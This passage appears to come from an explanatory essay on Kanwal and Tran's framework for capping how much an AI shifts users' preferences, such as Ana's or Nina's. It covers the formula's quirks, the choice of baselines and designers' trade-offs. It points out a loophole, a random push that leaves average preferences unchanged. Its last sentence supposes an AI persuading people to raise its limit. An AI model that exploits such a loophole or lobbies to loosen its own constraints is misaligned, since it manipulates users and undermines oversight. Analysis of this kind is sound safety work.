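The formula for this constraint has some odd effects. It adds up the distance from the baseline at every step, so lasting changes use more of the allowance than brief ones. If a tutor gives Nina a love of mathematics that lasts ten years, this uses 520 times as much as an equally large shift in a voter's opinions that lasts only the week of an election. The formula also compares average preferences. If Ana would have given animals a weight of ½ without the AI, an AI that tossed a coin and pushed her to 0 or 1 would leave the average unchanged and use none of its allowance.

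Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a starting point and leave the limits and baselines open. They suggest that a human tutor might be the right baseline for education, and that doing nothing would be the wrong one where people's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They also think the requirements should be stricter for AI with more influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to choose between staying close to inaction and deciding which kinds of influence are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran take the second option, and their constraints make those decisions visible. But Ana might later want more help from her AI than its limit allows. Somebody would then have to raise the limit, and an AI that could score higher under a looser limit would have a reason to persuade them to do so.
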